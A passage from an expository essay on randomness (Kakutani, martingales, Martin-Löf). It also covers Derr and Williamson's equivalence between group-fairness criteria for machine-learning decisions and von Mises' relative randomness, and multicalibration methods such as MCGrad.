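The sum is now $\tfrac12\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\tfrac1{16}+\dots\right)$, which stays below 1/3, so the gambler's typical gain is about 40%, even if he bets forever. A theorem of Shizuo Kakutani covers both cases. If the squares of the biases $p_n-\tfrac12$ have a finite sum, then any event that has probability 1 for a fair coin also has probability 1 for the drifting coins. So, with probability 1, the notebook passes Martin-Löf's test and any stricter test that a fair coin passes with probability 1.

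| Day | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.854 | 0.750 |
| 9 | 0.658 | 0.550 |
| 99 | 0.550 | 0.505 |
| 365 | 0.526 | 0.501 |

The management could have used a slightly smaller bias by replacing the square root with the power 0.51, since any power of $n+1$ above 1/2 makes the sum of squares finite. The coin for day 365 would then show a one with probability 0.525 instead of 0.526. No one could tell the two casinos apart from a notebook covering a single year, although the casino using the square root fails Martin-Löf's test and the other passes.

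The first casino's notebook obeys the law of the iterated logarithm despite its drift. A later chapter of van Lambalgen's work, *Place Selections Revisited*, includes the calculation. The drift adds about $\sqrt n$ surplus ones in $n$ days, and the natural swings, of size $B_n$, eventually outgrow this because of the factor $\ln\ln n$. If the bias shrinks more slowly, say as $n^{-0.4}$, the drift outgrows the swings and the ones eventually stay ahead for good. So the law of the iterated logarithm accounts for only part of the difference between Church's and Martin-Löf's definitions.

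Someone who used the notebook to predict the tosses on day 99 would expect half of them to be ones, and would be wrong under either formula. Van Lambalgen doesn't think this shows that von Mises' theory misleads the inspector. The customers bet on many tosses of a single day's coin, and he argues that the notebook is evidence only about tossing one coin a day over many days. No stricter definition of randomness would have helped the inspector, but about 1,500 tosses of the coin for day 365 would have made the first formula's bias fairly plain.

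### A list of martingales also has to come first

Replacing von Mises' selection rules with martingales does not remove the need to choose a family, because no sequence survives every martingale. Ville stated in 1936 that for every set of sequences of measure zero, there is a martingale that wins against all of them. A single sequence is such a set, and its martingale stakes everything on the sequence's next term at each step. This is Kamke's list of places in the form of a bet. Against Vitányi's 26 flips, it turns 1 into $2^{26}$, or about 67 million.

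If we fix a countable list of martingales first, there are sequences on which none of them wins, and the proof is shorter than Wald's. We combine the list into one martingale by dividing the starting capital as before. At each step, the two possible values of the next capital average to the present value, so at least one is no higher. We always write a digit that leads to such a value. The combined capital then never rises above 1, so no martingale on the list wins. Like Wald's sequences, this one is completely predictable to anyone who knows the list and the construction, and such a person can win with a martingale that is not on the list.

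Someone who fixes the tests before seeing the outcomes still has to decide what kind of tests to fix. For calculating the chance of winning a best-of-three set, the five selection rules are enough, and a sequence that leans towards ones forever will give the right answer. But a casino that pays out on a gambler's total winnings needs protection against martingales, and the same sequence would ruin it. Von Mises could at least have learned from a failed calculation that he had assumed too little, but van Lambalgen sees no such check on definitions that require a sequence to obey laws that hold with probability 1. No sequence can obey all of these laws, because for any sequence we might name, "the sequence differs from this one" is itself such a law.

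## What does relative randomness mean for statistics and fair machine learning?

Von Mises' examples were dice, lotteries and deaths among the insured. Derr and Williamson apply his definition of randomness to decisions computer programs make about people, such as who gets a loan, and their selection rules pick out groups of people. They posted the argument in 2022, and a longer version appeared in the *New England Journal of Statistics in Data Science*. As far as they know, nobody had applied von Mises' definition to machine learning before, in which programs learn from past data how to predict.

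Many definitions of a fair program require its predictions to be statistically independent of an attribute such as a person's sex. Kolmogorov called two events independent when the probability that both happen is the product of their probabilities. Derr and Williamson use a die to show how little this definition tells us by itself. With a fair die, the events "one or two" and "two or three" each have probability 1/3. Both happen only on a two, which has probability 1/6 instead of 1/9, so they are not independent. If we load the die so that it shows only twos and threes, equally often, the same events have probabilities 1/2 and 1. Both happen with probability 1/2, so they are now independent. We therefore can't say what independence means until we know what the probabilities mean, and von Mises at least had an answer to that.

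### Two models of a penguin colony

Statisticians usually assume that data points are independent draws from one distribution (independent and identically distributed, or "i.i.d."). Derr and Williamson contrast this assumption with von Mises' randomness by imagining a penguin colony in which some birds have flu.

The i.i.d. model treats each penguin as a separate toss of the same coin, so knowing whether one has flu doesn't help us predict whether the next one does. In von Mises' model, the colony is a single long sequence with a 1 for each sick penguin and a 0 for each healthy one. We use a second sequence, with a 1 for each female, as a selection rule. If flu is as frequent among the females as in the whole colony, the flu sequence is random relative to sex. Derr and Williamson call i.i.d. randomness "vertical" and von Mises' randomness "horizontal".

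Neither i.i.d. data nor relative randomness guarantees the other. Suppose that half the penguins are female and that they catch flu independently, each female with probability 0.3 and each male with probability 0.1. If a biologist picks penguins by lot and records their sex and health, the data are i.i.d., but flu is not random relative to sex, because its frequency is 0.3 among females and 0.2 overall. Now suppose that every nest holds one female and one male, and that if either catches flu, so does the other. Equal numbers of females and males are then sick, so flu is random relative to sex, but each penguin's health depends on its nestmate's.

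Derr and Williamson describe the two definitions as "orthogonal", partly because their selection rules, unlike von Mises', cannot depend on earlier outcomes. With von Mises' rules, we could go through the colony nest by nest and select the second penguin whenever the first is sick. Flu then has frequency 1 among the selected penguins, so the sequence is not random by his definition. Von Mises' randomness therefore covers much of what the i.i.d. assumption requires, and the two definitions differ less than Derr and Williamson suggest.

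Their version does give statisticians a clear way to state what they assume about a sample. Suppose the biologist tests only the penguins near the research station but wants to know how common flu is in the whole colony. "Near the station" is a selection rule, and the estimate is right only if flu is random relative to it. If sick penguins tend to shelter by the buildings, the estimate will be too high, however many the biologist tests there. The same requirement is part of the i.i.d. assumption that data are "drawn" independently, but Derr and Williamson complain that no textbook explains precisely what that involves. If the biologist has to name the rule, someone who knows penguins can question whether flu is random relative to it.

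### Equal rates are invariance under a rule

To apply this to fairness, we number the people a program makes decisions about and write 1 for each person it approves and 0 for each person it rejects. A group is also a sequence of zeros and ones, with a 1 at the place of each member, and this sequence serves as a selection rule. Derr and Williamson call the decisions fair to a set of groups if each group has the same limiting frequency of approvals as the whole population. This is also the condition for the decisions to be random relative to the rules that pick out those groups. So a sequence of decisions that has a limiting frequency is fair to the groups if and only if it is random relative to those rules.

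(Derr and Williamson call any rule that leaves the limiting frequency unchanged "admissible", whereas von Mises used the word for rules that do not use the outcomes they select.)

The equivalence covers three widely used fairness criteria, each applied to a different sequence. For *Independence*, the sequence is the decisions about everybody. For *Separation*, it is the decisions about people with the same true outcome, and for *Sufficiency*, it is the true outcomes of people who received the same decision.

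Suppose a bank approves 300 of 1,000 applicants, including 120 of the 400 in group A. Suppose also that 200 applicants in group A and 240 of the other 600 would repay a loan, and that everyone the bank approves would repay.

| Criterion | Sequence | Frequency in group A | Frequency overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Decisions about all applicants | 120/400 = 30% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| Separation | Decisions about those who would repay | 120/200 = 60% | 300/440 ≈ 68% |
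| Sufficiency (approved) | Repayment by those approved | 120/120 = 100% | 300/300 = 100% |
| Sufficiency (rejected) | Repayment by those rejected, had they got a loan | 80/280 ≈ 29% | 140/700 = 20% |

The same 300 approvals are random relative to group A in the first and third rows but not in the other two. Someone who wants to call the bank fair therefore has to choose a sequence as well as the groups.

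### Which groups, and when?

Independence requires equal approval rates, and the bank meets this requirement for group A. Suppose that 50 members of A are over sixty and that the bank approved 5 of them.

| Group | Members | Approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Group A | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Applicants outside A | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| Members of A over sixty | 50 | 5 | 10% |
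| Other members of A | 350 | 115 | 33% |

The decisions are fair if the family of rules contains only group A, but not if it also contains the members of A over sixty. A bank that has seen the table can report only the first three rows, and every figure in its report will be correct. Derr and Williamson mention this danger of "fairness by group-design". The bank is doing the same thing as someone who fits a family of selection rules to the sequence 0 1 0 1 ….

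A critic who chooses the groups afterwards has just as much freedom, and can name "the 700 people the bank rejected", whose approval rate is 0. This works the same way as Kamke's list of places, and only a bank that approves everybody or nobody is safe from it. Derr and Williamson conclude that "perfectly fair" data, which are fair to every possible group, either do not exist or are useless.

The over-sixties differ from the 700 because anybody could have named them without seeing any of the decisions. If we picked 50 of the 1,000 applicants by lot, we would get five or fewer approvals only about once in 1,800 draws. So if we had chosen this group independently of the decisions, its low approval rate would be good evidence that the decisions are related to age. But if the critic had searched through thousands of arbitrary groups of 50, finding one with a rate this low would not be surprising.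 With coin tosses, we would have no reason to look further. With applicants, we may still care about the 45 people whom the bank rejected, but we would need another reason to think it had treated them unfairly.

Checking fairness for large groups does not ensure fairness where those groups overlap, as Derr and Williamson point out in a footnote. Suppose the 1,000 applicants include 250 younger women, 250 younger men, 250 older women and 250 older men. The bank approves 25 of the younger women, 125 of the younger men, 125 of the older women and 25 of the older men. Women, men, younger people and older people all have an approval rate of 30%, but younger women and older men each have a rate of 10%. The earlier example of two coins and a device that shows whether they disagree has the same pattern.

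### Real groups are finite

The definition uses limiting frequencies in an infinite sequence of applicants. To apply it to real data, Derr and Williamson assume that the frequencies in a long enough record are close to the limits, an assumption they call "crucial and debatable".

Even if we look only at the record, a small group may be unable to match a required rate exactly. In a group of seven people, two approvals give a rate of 29% and three give 43%, so the rate can't be 30%. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) likewise notes that decisions about finite groups may satisfy an equality requirement only approximately. So we have to choose a tolerance, as with Kolmogorov's finite tables. At a tolerance of 20 percentage points, even the over-sixties pass.

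A bank that knows the groups beforehand can arrange equal approval rates with Wald's recipe. It sorts the applicants by the combination of groups they belong to and approves three in every ten within each combination. This works well with a few groups. But ten groups can form $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, more than the number of applicants, so most combinations will contain one person or nobody, too few to approve three in ten.

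This recipe ignores who would repay. Derr and Williamson say that enforcing fairness introduces randomness into a program's predictions, and that this explains why fairer predictions are usually less accurate. The claim about accuracy seems right, since a program that must give equal rates cannot use all its information about the groups. But "randomness" can mislead here. The bank could instead rank the members of each combination by how likely they are to repay and approve the top three in ten. Anyone who knew the ranking could predict every decision, although the decisions would be random relative to the groups.

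### Does the ethics follow from the equation?

Randomness is an assumption that people make when they model data, and fairness is an ethical matter. Derr and Williamson argue that if the two are equivalent, then choosing a family of selection rules is an ethical choice, and demanding fairness is a modelling assumption. They conclude that being fair is "precisely as hard" as defining randomness, and that neither problem has a universally right answer.

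The ethical conclusion is less well supported than the equation it is drawn from. If the applicants are numbered in order of arrival, those in prime places form a group of 168 people, and the equivalence applies to them just as it applies to group A. Yet if the bank approved only 42 of them, or 25%, nobody would have a complaint as a prime-numbered applicant. Someone who chooses selection rules for testing a die is not making an ethical choice either. The choice of groups matters ethically when their members have some claim to equal treatment, and the mathematics doesn't determine who has such a claim. Derr and Williamson partly accept this. They write that the equivalence holds only because these criteria rest on a very "reductionist" view of fairness, and that fairness and randomness are both richer concepts than this.

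The definition of a collective does not specify which selection rules to use, and the definition of equal rates does not specify which groups to compare. In both cases somebody has to choose and give reasons, but the reasons are of different kinds. We can work out the five rules we need for a best-of-three set from the scoring system, whereas a bank has no such system for deciding whether to check the approval rate of people over sixty.

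Equal rates are also only one idea of fairness. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) lists individual, counterfactual and causal fairness as alternatives to comparing groups, and discusses the view that a system is fair if every group reaches a minimum level of benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes between complaints that a person is treated worse than others and complaints that a person is not treated as they should be. If a bank rejects everybody, every group anyone could name has the same rate, so no applicant can complain of being treated worse than others, but those who would have repaid can complain that they should have been approved.

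A more basic objection is that properties of a program's output may be the wrong thing to examine. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that they have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people", and that we have to study such systems within the organisations that use them. A list of loan approvals does not show what interest the bank charges, or whether it discouraged some people from applying. This objection applies to any family of groups, no matter when it was chosen.

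### Would Martin-Löf's definition settle the groups?

If there were one correct definition of randomness, the equivalence would seem to give us one correct list of groups. Derr and Williamson use this to argue against any such definition. They write that accepting Martin-Löf randomness as universal amounts to fixing the selection rules as the "partial computable" ones, those a program can carry out, even if it sometimes runs forever without answering.

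This is only half right. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) proves that applying one of Church's selection rules to a Martin-Löf random sequence selects either finitely many terms or another Martin-Löf random sequence, so the limiting frequency does not change. But a sequence can keep the same limiting frequency under all of Church's rules without being Martin-Löf random, as Ville's sequences show and as Derr and Williamson acknowledge in an appendix. A bank could therefore have the same limiting approval rate for every group a program can pick out while never having more rejections than approvals at any point, and its list of decisions would not be Martin-Löf random.

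The slip barely affects their argument, which needs only the correct half. A Martin-Löf random list of decisions would be fair to every partial computable group, but they find the ethical meaning of such groups "completely unclear". We also don't know that the groups we care about are partial computable, because there may be no program that can work out which applicants in an endless list are women. A list of 1,000 applicants has the opposite problem, because every group in it is computable, including the 700 applicants the bank rejected.

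### Judging forecasts group by group

Researchers also apply group-wise tests to forecasts. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the people they give an 80% chance of repaying a loan do repay. *Multicalibration* requires this within each of many groups, which may overlap. We can read this as a condition like von Mises'. "Take the people over sixty whose forecast is 80%" is a selection rule applied before anyone knows who repays, and the frequency of repayment among the people selected must match the forecast.

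Suppose a bank gives 200 of its 1,000 applicants an 80% chance of repaying, and 160 of them repay. The forecasts look right. But if 40 of the 200 are over sixty and only 24 of those repay, the frequency for them is 60%. To measure such errors, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, use the quantity

$$\Delta_{h,g}=\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,h(X)\,g(f(X))\,(Y-f(X))\,]\,\bigr|,$$

where $f(X)$ is the forecast for a person with features $X$, and $Y$ is 1 if the person repays and 0 otherwise. The function $h$ is 1 for members of the group, $g$ is 1 if the forecast lies in the chosen range, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everybody. For the 40 people over sixty we expected 32 repayments and got 24, so $\Delta = 8/1{,}000 = 0.008$. Because the average runs over everybody, a large error about a small group produces a small $\Delta$. Tax and colleagues therefore divide by a factor that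 reflects how much chance variation to expect in a group of that size.

Researchers usually name the groups first. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), for example, tests income forecasts on 195,665 census records with 10 groups, based on characteristics such as race, sex, age and marital status. A fixed list prevents people from fitting the groups to the results, but the groups can be based only on characteristics recorded in the data.

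It also matters whether a group depends on the forecasts. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) studies forecasters who make $T$ predictions one at a time against an adversary. If membership of a group can depend on the forecast itself, the total error must grow at least in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, even with only three non-overlapping groups. If the groups do not depend on the forecasts, a forecaster can simply run a separate ordinary calibration method for each combination of groups. Wald sorted the places of his sequence in the same way.

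Tax and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, think companies rarely use multicalibration partly because they have to name groups. Practitioners may not have decided which groups to protect, and the definitions change with laws and policies. With Tax and colleagues' method, MCGrad, users name only the features that matter, such as age and country. The program then fits decision trees that split people by these features and by their current forecasts. It corrects the forecasts in any branch where it finds an error, and repeats the process until the corrections stop improving predictions on data it set aside.

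In tests on live systems, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard correction that applies one curve to all forecasts, on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 models on another Meta platform, it reduced overall calibration error for 86.0% and improved log loss, a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes, for 88.7%. These figures measure overall forecast quality, so they do not show that forecasts improved for any particular group.

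MCGrad uses outcomes to find its groups, but it searches within a family fixed in advance. The user chooses the features before the search begins, and the program considers only groups that trees can build from them. Held-out data guard against groups that fit the training data by chance. The user now chooses features in advance instead of groups, and this choice can go wrong in the same way. If the user leaves out age, MCGrad can find the error about people over sixty only through another feature that varies with age.
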